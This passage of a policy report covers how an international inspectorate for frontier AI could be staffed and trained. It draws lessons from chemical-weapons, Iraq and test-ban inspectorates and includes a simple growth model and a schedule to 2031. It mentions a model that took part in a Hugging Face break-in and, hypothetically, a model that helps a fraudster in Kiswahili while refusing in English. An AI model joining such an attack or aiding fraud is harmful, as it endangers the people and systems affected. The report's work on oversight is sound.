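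New York's problem with demand mostly doesn't carry over to AI developers. Nobody could check every employer in the city, but a regulator with ten developers to watch would notice if one failed to file a report. The regulator would still need skilled people to tell good reports from bad ones. Two or three could probably read ten reports a year, but they would come from the same small group as the auditors. Without them, a state could easily repeat the city's mistake of finding one problem where there were 17.

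A frontier law could also create demand for the wrong kind of audit. New York required a short calculation, and that is what employers bought. The Illinois audit could have a similar problem, because it checks only whether a developer follows its own framework.

Frontier developers may be as unready for audits as defence suppliers. An auditor can't check a release decision that nobody recorded. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the 110 requirements itself, admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it paid for and the official one that followed. It earns its income from outside assessment and so has a reason to favour it, but few organisations volunteer that their own checks were weak. Developers could hold a practice audit a year before the first compulsory one, which would also give new auditors practice.

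Slow approval would do more damage in frontier AI than it did in medical devices. The absence of two more medical device bodies made little difference when 42 were approved, but if only four organisations can test a model for a particular danger, leaving two of them waiting halves the capacity. Regulators could avoid this by giving experienced evaluators provisional approval while reviewing their full applications. CMMC's first 73 assessors were also provisional. Provisional approval should have an expiry date, because otherwise it could become permanent if nobody wants to lose the capacity.

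AI auditing has almost the same lack of standards as these earlier cases, and waiting for standards may help less than it would in other fields. CMMC still uses a 2020 version of its security standard, although the standards agency replaced it in May 2024. Officials told GAO that updating the training and exams could take up to a year even after the rules change. Defence suppliers can tolerate that delay because strong passwords and access controls don't go out of date quickly. It would be too long for frontier AI evaluators, which is another reason to keep test methods out of the law itself.

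Postponement also leaves a larger gap in frontier AI than in medical devices. European hospitals could keep buying devices certified under the old rules, so someone had at least inspected them once. If a state postponed frontier audits, the public would rely mostly on the developer's own account and any outside tests the developer had agreed to.

A sudden suspension would also do harm. An assessor who loses CMMC work can take another job in computer security and might come back later. A frontier evaluator who lost audit work would probably get the best offers from AI developers, and accepting one would create a conflict of interest if the audits resumed. Governments could reduce this risk by paying evaluation organisations a retainer so they could keep their staff through a delay.

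Illinois has about a year to prepare before its audits begin in 2028. The European delay shows how easily that time can be wasted. Background checks, provisional approvals and practice audits can all start before anyone has agreed on a standard, and the background checks alone could take several months.

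## How international weapons inspectorates trained their first inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and don't make new ones. Its founders began training inspectors before the treaty behind it took effect. The United Nations got inspectors into Iraq much faster in 1991 by borrowing experts from governments, but this later damaged trust in the inspectors. The organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban has trained stand-in inspectors for years, although it has no power to inspect. All of them had to find people for work that hardly anyone had done before, as an AI inspectorate would.

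### Planning for chemical weapons inspections

Governments were thinking about staff while still negotiating the treaty. Canada discussed what inspectors would need in *Factors Involved in Determining Verification Inspectorate Personnel and Resource Requirements* (Conference on Disarmament, 1988). Switzerland formed a national group on inspector training in 1990. By October 1991 Finland had written a basic course on chemical analysis for inspectors (listed in Conference on Disarmament, 1992).

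The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993. The signatories set up a preparatory commission the same day, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997). Within 15 weeks, six countries had submitted papers on training. In December the commission adopted a three-module training scheme, conditions for trainees' contracts, and guidelines for sharing costs with host countries. The OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission* gives these dates.

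The commission's staff first assumed that training would begin in August 1994. But the treaty could take effect only 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, and the 65th ratification didn't come until the end of October 1996. The delay was lucky, because in August 1994 governments had not offered enough places for the second and third training modules, and the shortage continued into 1995. Of the 1,413 applications the staff screened, 49% did not meet the main requirements in the vacancy notices. If 65 countries had ratified by July 1994, the treaty would have taken effect in January 1995 with hardly anyone ready to inspect.

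### Selection and training

The commission wanted people who already had a trade. The OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) contains the vacancy notices for the second group of trainees. Chemical engineers needed at least six years of hands-on work in a plant, or ten for a senior post, and years in sales or business management didn't count. Weapons specialists needed six years with munitions and some experience handling chemical agents. During the course, trainees received 75% of base salary ($2,526 or $3,001 a month, depending on grade) plus a daily allowance. Those who passed could expect a fixed-term contract.

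Even so, only a few inspectors in the first two groups had any experience of chemical weapons or of how countries make them, according to the OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004). The organisation hired chemists, engineers and munitions experts and taught them about these weapons. It relied for this training on the few countries that had experience with chemical weapons, and on others with programmes for protecting people against them.

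The first 148 trainees started on 12 January 1997 and had 20 weeks of training.

| Module | What trainees did | Hosts included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A seven-week basic course for everyone | France, India, the Netherlands |
| 2 | Courses in each specialism, such as the destruction of chemical weapons | The Netherlands, Russia, Switzerland |
| 3 | Trial inspections on site | China, the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Japan, Romania, Slovakia |

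Trainees had to take every module, however expert they were. The commission's advisers wanted them to get used to working together, and wanted to watch them closely enough to pick out future team leaders.

Each host signed an agreement with the commission. The Dutch one, *Agreement for the training course for OPCW inspector and inspection assistant candidates* (Tractatenblad, 1997), provided for 70 to 95 trainees to take the first module at an air base in Woensdrecht. The Dutch taught a syllabus the commission had approved and graded trainees on the commission's forms. The commission chose the trainees, paid for their travel, reimbursed agreed costs and could send its own instructors. The two sides signed the agreement on 16 January, four days after training began, and backdated it.

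This division of labour let the commission borrow buildings and teachers while still controlling whom it hired. But the inspectors were learning from countries they would later inspect, and a host could in principle teach them to look in the wrong places. Russia, for example, taught two courses on destroying chemical weapons when it had a vast arsenal of them and had not yet ratified the treaty. Spreading the training over 14 countries made it harder for any one of them to do much damage.

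### The first inspections

The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997, when the trainees were in their 16th week and, strictly speaking, no inspector was ready. By 23 May the director-general, José Bustani, had decided to appoint 110 inspectors and four assistants, although most were still doing trial inspections. Another 32 trainees had gone home early to prepare for work in the United States in late June.

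According to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), 135 people finished the course, and the organisation hired 111 of them straight away. It couldn't hire the other 24 at first because their countries had not ratified the treaty, but 14 of them joined later that year. Training people before the organisation had legal authority therefore left only ten of them, about 7%, without a job there by December. This loss was small compared with the benefit of having inspectors in the field within two months of the treaty taking effect.

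Inspectors had carried out 66 inspections by the end of August, according to CBW Conventions Bulletin's *Progress in The Hague* (1997), and 125 by the end of the year. *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency* (Leklem, 1998) puts the first-year total at more than 200 inspections in 25 countries.

These totals make the work look more varied than it was. The OPCW keeps inspectors permanently at plants that are destroying weapons, and counts each change of team there as one inspection. In 1997, inspectors spent 61% of their 7,565 days in the field watching weapons being destroyed in the United States, and only 8% at sites that handle dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes.

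With about 125 inspectors, that is 60 days each in the seven months from June. At that rate, each inspector would spend about 15 calendar weeks a year, or 21 working weeks of five days. The illustrative headcount for AI auditors assumed 30 deployable weeks a year. Its more pessimistic version, with 20 weeks and 60 people for ten developers, may be closer to what a new inspectorate can manage at first.

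The inspectors could probably have done more. Only 36% of the countries that owed the OPCW a declaration of their weapons and chemical sites sent it on time, and inspectors couldn't check the others until they arrived. Many countries also paid late. In the summer Bustani warned that he might have to cut back inspections and stop recruiting. The OPCW still ended the year with 36 million guilders of its 89 million budget unspent, partly because the money arrived too late to hire people and buy equipment. An AI inspectorate could also be idle if developers were slow to declare their models or governments were slow to pay.

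### Later recruits

More than 1,500 people applied for the second course, which began in January 1998 with about 80 trainees, or about 5% of applicants. ARENA accepts the same share for its AI safety bootcamp. At the opening ceremony, Bustani said the first inspections had shown that inspectors needed political judgement as well as technical training, since a chance remark that was acceptable in one country could give serious offence in another (Voorhoeve and Bustani, 1998, *Opening Ceremony for the Inauguration of OPCW Training Group B*).

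The third group, in 2004, had only seven weeks of initial training. The OPCW shortened the course mainly to save money, but it could do so because it now had experienced inspectors, whom the first inspectors did not have to learn from. They taught most of the lessons and then took the 20 recruits along on real inspections.

Even the shorter course took about 100 staff a total of 570 working days to develop, or more than 28 days per recruit. They gave 175 lectures and handed each recruit 5,000 pages of material. Instructors did much of the preparation outside working hours because they also had inspections to do. An AI inspectorate that expected its few experienced evaluators to both teach and inspect would have the same difficulty.

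### Borrowed experts in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear inspections. The first team entered Iraq in mid-May, about six weeks after the order.

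UNSCOM could move quickly because governments lent it experts and usually kept paying them. Many came from defence ministries and weapons laboratories, so they already knew what a weapons programme looked like. They were often very good at the work and supervised the destruction of large quantities of Iraqi chemical weapons.

But borrowed inspectors still had employers at home, and Iraq had long accused them of spying. In January 1999, soon after the inspectors had left the country, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had its own reasons for obstructing the inspectors, since it had hidden weapons programmes from them for years, but the reports made its accusation much harder to dismiss, and UNSCOM never went back.

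In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's staff were international civil servants, and the UN Charter forbids such staff to take instructions from any government. The UN paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue, so the commission didn't depend on governments to cover salaries or pay their UN dues on time.

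According to UNMOVIC, the UN appointed Hans Blix as the inspectorate's chairman in January 2000, and the Security Council approved his plan for the organisation in April. UNMOVIC (2000) reported to the Council that the first training course began on 11 July, about six months after Blix's appointment, and ran until 10 August, with 44 people of some 19 nationalities. Al Bawaba reported that about half got full-time jobs and half joined a roster of people who could be called up. The trainees included civil engineers, who learned to spot possible military uses of an innocent-looking factory.

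A second course began in France in November, with 58 people. The lectures covered the commission's mandate, its rights and obligations, and Iraq's banned weapons programmes, according to UNMOVIC (2000). Blix expected to have 72 trained inspectors on the roster by the end of that course. UN officials thought he needed two to three times as many, or roughly 144 to 216, according to Al Bawaba's *UN* (2000). By May 2001 the commission had reached its fourth course, in Ottawa, where Blix gave his *Lecture at the fourth training course for future staff of UNMOVIC* (2001).

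Iraq refused to let inspectors in until late 2002, so a full-time inspectorate would have had little to do for two years, whereas people on the roster could keep their ordinary jobs. The first inspectors arrived on 27 November, according to the Acronym Institute. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reports that UNMOVIC and the nuclear inspectors carried out more than 350 inspections in two months. The OPCW had carried out 125 in seven months, but its teams often stayed at a destruction plant for weeks, while a visit in Iraq could take just a day.

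UNMOVIC withdrew its inspectors in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion. It kept training people afterwards and had more than 300 experts on its roster, according to SourceWatch's *United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*.

A roster doesn't fully solve the problem of divided loyalty, because someone who works for a defence ministry most of the year still has to think about that employer's opinion. But the UN chose, trained and paid these inspectors itself, and they answered to Blix while in Iraq. That made it harder, though not impossible, for a government to send its own agent.

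### Rehearsing for the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 will take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. The treaty's preparatory commission held its first session in November 1996, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *First CTBTO Preparatory Commission meeting* (1996). The commission runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect an explosion, but nobody can send inspectors to the site until the treaty is in force.

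In the meantime it trains stand-in inspectors, many of them from national scientific institutions. They take courses over several years and then join a large field exercise. One took place in 2008 at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In another, in Jordan in 2014, a team spent about five weeks searching for signs of an imaginary nuclear explosion, using clues the organisers had prepared.

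The organisers of an exercise know what there is to find, so they can tell whether the team missed it. The hidden-ability exam suggested earlier for AI evaluators would work the same way. Exercises also show whether equipment arrives and works in a desert. They prepare inspectors less well for a country that has something to hide, because the host of an exercise wants it to succeed. The stand-ins change jobs and forget what they learned, so the commission has to keep training new people and retraining the old ones.

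### What AI inspectors could copy

The four bodies differed greatly in how long they took to start work.

| Body | First inspectors | Preparation | Time from founding to first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Hired from 148 trainees | 20 weeks | Nearly four and a half years, from the preparatory commission |
| UNSCOM | Mostly lent by governments | Short briefings | About six weeks |
| UNMOVIC | Its own staff and a roster | One month | Nearly three years, mostly spent waiting for Iraq |
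| Test-ban commission | Stand-ins | Repeated courses and exercises | None yet after 30 years |

No AI treaty provides for inspectors, so there is no preparatory commission to train them. But governments don't need a treaty to start training people. The UK AI Security Institute already has evaluators, free software and a large set of practice tests, and could run a course for other countries' staff. Some trainees would never become international inspectors, but national regulators could still use them.

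A syllabus for AI inspectors would be harder to prepare in advance. The OPCW's training modules were adopted more than three years before training began, and nerve agents had not changed in that time. An AI course would be out of date after such a wait, so an AI commission could agree early on the skills inspectors need and let instructors update the lessons until shortly before teaching them.

An AI inspection agency would find only some of the experts it needs as easily as the OPCW did. It could hire from the many programmers with six years' experience and teach them about evaluation, as the OPCW taught chemists about weapons. But the people who know frontier models best mostly work for the few companies it would inspect. By contrast, a chemical engineer might have worked at any of thousands of plants, so a tie to one of them hardly mattered.

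Those companies are also in very few countries. The OPCW's first 126 inspectors and assistants had 48 nationalities, and the largest group, from India, had 13 people, according to OPCW (1998). An AI inspectorate would struggle to match that range of nationalities, and a Chinese developer might well object to a team made up mostly of Americans. Copying the OPCW's rule that only citizens of member states can be inspectors would make recruitment harder still if either the United States or China didn't join.

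Trainee AI inspectors have no dependable equivalent of the seven countries that hosted trial inspections, because they can practise at a real developer only with the company's permission. However, a convincing practice site is cheaper to set up for AI than for chemistry. An agency could create a mock developer with a freely available model, invented safety records and an undeclared training run, then reuse it with changes for each class. Trainees would still need some visits to real companies, where busy engineers and cautious lawyers would be harder to deal with than actors playing them. A treaty could require member states to arrange such visits before it took effect.

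Governments could immediately lend an AI agency staff from their national institutes, and the pay gap would make this tempting. In 1997 an OPCW inspector earned about $53,000 to $68,000 a year, roughly twice that in today's money. METR's advertised pay for researchers starts far above that. An agency paying ordinary international salaries would have trouble hiring such researchers, but a government that lent them could keep paying their existing salaries.

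Borrowed staff would probably cause more suspicion in AI inspections than they did in Iraq. An inspector could learn how a company trains its models, which would be valuable to a rival company or government. The OPCW limited this risk by showing staff only the parts of a declaration they needed for their work, and in practice fewer than ten people had access to any one declaration. An AI agency could do the same. Like the OPCW, it could also borrow teachers and training sites but employ the inspectors itself. A common fund could pay them salaries closer to the market rate.

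A roster would suit an agency that inspects only occasionally, but it doesn't create any new experts. Half of METR's staff could sign up and then all be busy when the agency needed them. If members stopped testing models between inspections, their skills would also go out of date faster than those of UNMOVIC's engineers. The OPCW requires even its full-time inspectors to take refresher training every year. An AI roster would need at least that, with a practical test on current models. The agency would also have to pay members' employers enough that they would release staff at short notice.

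## How quickly an international agency could train an AI inspectorate

An international agency could probably have a first team of about 20 AI inspectors by October 2027, if national institutes lent it experienced evaluators. It could reach 40 people free for fieldwork sometime between April 2028 and April 2029, depending mostly on how many trainees each experienced person can supervise. Governments would probably take longer to agree on whom the inspectors may inspect.

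### What exists in late 2026

The nearest thing to an international inspectorate is a network of national AI institutes that governments set up in 2024. Its ten members come from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance for third-party evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, elicitation, comparable scoring and keeping logs. The announcement describes guidance, tools and discussion papers, but no training course.

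The network has also run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the records of all three published exercises to list what each institute did. The first was a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025 the institutes tested models in several languages and on cybersecurity, and in July 2025 they tested agents. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise.

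These tests train people, though unevenly. In February 2025 Kenyan staff labelled and analysed models' answers in Kiswahili, and by July they were building new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But there is no record that they ran any models. The lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own software. Kenyan staff therefore got practice in designing tests, one of an evaluator's main skills, but little or none in elicitation. Canada had a similar role, so a lack of money can't fully explain Kenya's limited part, and either country may have chosen its role.

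A new group for independent evaluation launched in New York in September, with UN officials present. Johnson reports that in the closing speech, California state senator Jerry McNerney asked countries and AI companies to create standards committees. The group is less than three months old, so even if it starts training people immediately, it will have no experienced graduates for some time.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building,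 which could pay for training. Neither the framework nor the fund trains anyone yet, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue both.

### Where the experienced evaluators are

In every joint test, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models and built the software for analysing the results. The main leads were Singapore, Britain and, in the pilot, the United States. All ten members except Kenya and Canada have run models in at least one exercise, so an agency could borrow people with this experience from only eight employers.

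A narrow group of evaluators can miss problems. In the test of agents, the software judging the results was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and the Kenyans, who were best placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, had no control over the scoring. An inspection team with the same gap might approve a model that refuses to help a fraudster in English but helps one in Kiswahili.

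Experience of auditing AI systems already in use is just as concentrated. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted fewer than 20 published outside audits and assessments of such systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. It found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Most of the audits examined systems such as hospital software or face recognition, so the count is weak evidence of who could test a frontier model. But people who have audited any AI system would be natural recruits for the company side of an inspection. They are scarce in rich countries too. In a survey the paper cites, only 37% of self-described practitioners had taken part in an audit.

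Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the underlying problem is money, because people acquire skills when someone requires audits and pays for them. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out audits in these regions and would gain from more funding. Still, the number of American defence cybersecurity assessors more than tripled in 16 months once the rules were final. METR, however, says it can raise money but can't find people. Both accounts may be right, because funding attracts applicants within months but training their teachers takes much longer.

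Adan and colleagues add that money won't help much if someone else still decides what to test. They want each participant in a joint test to get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The network could do this at its next exercise without a treaty. Countries can be left out even when the work doesn't need expensive hardware. Adan and colleagues describe a fetal ultrasound study, led from Barcelona, that ran on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but nobody from those countries designed the evaluation or analysed the results.

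### A simple growth model

Suppose an agency starts with *E* experienced evaluators. In each training cycle a share *a* of them leaves, each supervises *k* trainees, and a share *p* of the trainees qualifies. At the end of the cycle the agency has:

experienced staff = *E* × (1 − *a* + *k* × *p*)

With *E* = 20, *a* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.75, the staff grows by 55% per cycle if each experienced person supervises one trainee, from 20 to 31, 48, 74 and then 115. The agency passes 100, the illustrative headcount for 25 developers, after four cycles. If each supervises two trainees, it has 46 people after one cycle and 106 after two.

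All these inputs are illustrative, and the evidence for them varies:

- **Starting staff (*E* = 20).** Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that national AI safety institutes have a few dozen staff on average. If the eight that have run models had 30 each, 20 people would be 8% of the total. The share of their evaluators would be higher, because institutes also employ managers and policy staff.
- **Share who leave (*a* = 0.2).** This is a guess. With two cycles a year it means losing 36% of staff annually, which is high for most employers but plausible if AI companies are trying to hire the same people.
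- **Trainees per experienced person (*k* = 1 or 2).** The MATS fellowship has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or 1.2 each. Two would be ambitious.
- **Share who qualify (*p* = 0.75).** The chemical weapons inspectorate immediately hired 111 of its first 148 trainees, which is exactly 75%, although 91% had finished the course.

Each cycle is six months of supervised work, as assumed earlier. Programmers would first need about four months of courses, but this adds to the total only once, because each later class could take the courses while the previous one was under supervision. The agency would reach 100 people in 28 months if *k* is 1, or 16 months if it is 2.

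The formula is too optimistic in counting evaluators as supervisors the day after they qualify. They could reasonably need another six months of ordinary work first. The table gives the number of cycles needed to reach 100 people, with and without this delay. Each row changes one input and leaves the others at *E* = 20, *a* = 0.2, *k* = 1 and *p* = 0.75.

| Change | New staff supervise at once | New staff wait one cycle |
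|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 7 |
| Half a trainee each (*k* = 0.5) | 10 | 21 |
| Two trainees each (*k* = 2) | 2 | 3 |
| 10% leave per cycle | 4 | 5 |
| 40% leave per cycle | 6 | 42 |
| Half of trainees qualify | 7 | 11 |
| 90% of trainees qualify | 4 | 5 |
| Start with 10 people | 6 | 9 |
| Start with 40 people | 3 | 4 |

In the original formula, the number of trainees per supervisor (*k*) matters most. Halving the share who qualify would have the same effect as halving *k*, because the formula multiplies the two. Losing staff seems to matter less, unless new people have to wait before supervising. With that delay, an agency that loses 40% of its staff in each cycle needs 21 years to reach 100, because so many people leave just as they become able to teach. An agency should therefore protect its supervisors' time and pay its graduates enough to stay, even if that means starting with a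 smaller class.

Supervising more trainees also leaves less time for inspections. If each trainee takes up one day of an experienced person's week, 20 experienced people with two trainees each have the equivalent of 12 people left for fieldwork. At four field staff per developer, as in the earlier example, they could cover three developers. With one trainee each, they could cover four. An agency that has no legal power to inspect yet would lose little by choosing the faster growth, and AI tools that check trainees' routine work might make that growth easier.

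### Three ways to staff an inspectorate

The agency could borrow staff from national institutes, keep a roster of academics and contractors, or hire a permanent corps. The speeds in the table are estimates that assume governments have already agreed to the arrangement.

| Route | Speed | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lent by national institutes | Weeks to a few months | Low for the agency, since governments can keep paying salaries | Weakest towards governments |
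| Roster of academics and contractors | A few months | Paid by the day, plus retraining | Varies by person; many have ties to AI companies |
| Permanent corps | About one to two years for 40 field staff, with borrowed teachers | $11 million to $20 million a year for 40 people at METR's advertised pay | Strongest, if the agency controls its own budget |

After the spying accusations in Iraq, the agency might, as a safeguard, bar lent staff from inspecting developers based in their own country. Because so many frontier developers are American, this rule would leave American evaluators with few companies to inspect. They would be more useful as teachers, and the agency could send other people to inspect the developers.

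Experts on a roster do less work than the same number of permanent staff. Europe appointed 60 independent AI experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). If each gave four weeks a year, like the part-time academics in the earlier example, they would do the work of eight permanent staff. A roster is best for skills an agency needs only occasionally, such as a particular language.

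Outside experts also bring conflicts of interest. The UN has a panel of 40 scientists who assess research on AI. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Its members write reports, but people on an inspection roster would see unreleased models and confidential records, so they would need to disclose more about their interests. The agency could also hire organisations for a particular test. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia for audits when one organisation lacks some of the expertise. However, METR and its peers already have agreements with the developers they would inspect.

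A permanent corps would cost the agency the most, though the sum is small by government standards. Salaries would total about $10 million to $20 million. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of a national AI safety institute at $10 million. Split equally among 21 countries, the salaries would cost each country about $500,000 to $1 million. Computing would cost extra. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in using $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied for free, according to The Next Web, and it used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An inspectorate should be able to pay for such work itself. Ten investigations of that size a year would cost $4 million.

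The best arrangement would combine all three. The agency could borrow 20 people mainly to teach, keep a roster for rare subjects, and let its own employees lead the inspections as soon as they were ready. The loans should have a fixed end date to limit governments' influence, and because national institutes will want their evaluators back.

### Delays a national body avoids

A government can give its own institute a budget and legal powers without other countries' agreement. An international agency needs governments to agree on what it may do, and even weak UN bodies take time to set up. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and adopted its terms in August 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The Dialogue held its first full session in July 2026, 22 months after governments agreed to create it.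 Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the UN's new arrangements "mostly powerless". Governments would presumably argue longer over a body that could demand a company's records.

In September 2026 leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider creating an organisation that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 signatories (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Two rival inspectorates would compete for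 the same few evaluators.

The inspected country also has to let the inspectors in. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". The Council created the Iraq inspectorate within weeks, but the United States and China can each veto an AI inspectorate.

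The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. This leaves room for an inspectorate with a smaller mandate, since the two countries might accept a joint team that investigates a serious accident before they accept routine inspections.

Other countries could use access to their markets instead. In a message to the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in those markets. A coalition could go further and admit only models that its inspectors had examined. An American developer might then let the inspectors in even without a treaty with the United States. The American government could retaliate or forbid the company to cooperate, so this would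 work only for a coalition whose market was too large to give up.

In a lighter design, the agency would inspect national regulators instead of AI companies. Stan Karanasios, an Australian academic quoted in Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026), suggests the International Civil Aviation Organization as one model for AI. That organisation audits how well governments supervise aviation, while national authorities inspect the airlines. An AI agency like this would need far fewer people and see fewer company secrets. But it would depend on each country having competent inspectors, and a government could protect a favoured domestic company.

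An agency that inspects companies needs a mix of nationalities. The first 20 staff would come from at most eight institutes, but the trainees could come from anywhere. If the first class had 40 people, 30 of them qualified and 16 of the original 20 staff stayed, almost two thirds of the agency would be new recruits. Guterres's proposed fund could pay for trainees from poorer countries. A strict quota for each country would be a mistake at first, because it could exclude good candidates from a very small pool.

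Security vetting takes a national body several months. It might take an international agency longer, because China would be unlikely to accept an American security clearance, or the United States a Chinese one. The agency would need its own checks, and member states would probably want a right to object to inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has 30 days to reject any inspector on the list it receives.

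Inspectors also need legal immunity for their official work. Without it, an inspector who tests a model's attack code could be prosecuted under computer-crime laws, and a developer could sue over a suspected leak. International officials usually get this protection through a treaty or an agreement with the host country. The agency's head should be able to waive it, since immunity would also protect an inspector who sold secrets.

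Vetting and the legal work on immunity can happen while trainees take their courses. Talks on the mandate can too, if governments are willing to pay for training before they know what the inspectors will be allowed to do.

### A schedule

The schedule below assumes that by May 2027, when the UN Dialogue next meets, national institutes will have agreed to lend 20 evaluators. The first trainees start their courses in June and their supervised work in October. Meanwhile, the borrowed evaluators practise together by inspecting a mock developer. New staff wait one cycle before supervising anyone. The other inputs are *a* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.75.

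| Stage | What the agency has | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First team | 20 borrowed evaluators who can inspect a developer that agrees to it | October 2027 |
| Working inspectorate | About 40 people free for fieldwork, enough for ten developers, and a legal right to inspect | People: April 2028 if *k* is 2, April 2029 if it is 1. Legal right: September 2029 |
| Self-renewing profession | More than 100 people, almost all of them former trainees, who teach the next ones | April 2031 |

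The first team would be ready a month before Guterres's deadline for a global framework. The date for the legal right assumes that governments agree in principle by that deadline and then take another 22 months, as they did with the Dialogue. That is optimistic, because at the Chemical Weapons Convention's pace, an AI treaty signed in November 2027 would take effect in early 2032.

Training early would still be worthwhile. If the agency waited until September 2029 to start its courses, it would not have 40 people free for fieldwork until July 2030 at the earliest, or July 2031 if each experienced person supervised one trainee. Inspectors trained earlier could meanwhile work for national regulators or inspect developers that volunteer.

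If 20% left in every cycle, only about four of the 20 borrowed evaluators would still be there by April 2031. The agency could then replace its own losses fairly easily. With 100 staff and 20 leaving per cycle, it would need 27 trainees at a time, about as many as ARENA teaches in one class. For this to be a profession, and not only one agency's training scheme, these evaluators would also need jobs at national regulators and audit firms that recognised their qualification.

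Being refused entry is one of several things that could ruin the schedule. If both the United States and China refused inspections, and no coalition could secure them by using market access as leverage, the agency would have trained inspectors with hardly anyone to inspect. The inspectors could test released models, as outsiders do now, but would see no internal records.

The institutes might also keep their best people. If the agency started with ten evaluators and each supervised one trainee, it would have 40 people free for fieldwork in October 2030 instead of April 2029. Governments could reduce this risk by paying the institutes to hire replacements before the loans began.

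The most damaging failure would be losing trained inspectors to AI companies. If 40% left in each cycle and each experienced person supervised one trainee, the agency would have only about 30 staff in April 2031, after training more than 100 people. Waiting periods before inspectors could join those companies would help, but the agency would also have to bring its pay closer to what the companies offer. It would also have to keep retraining the people who stayed. If each spent one month in six learning new methods, the agency would need 48 people to do the fieldwork of 40.
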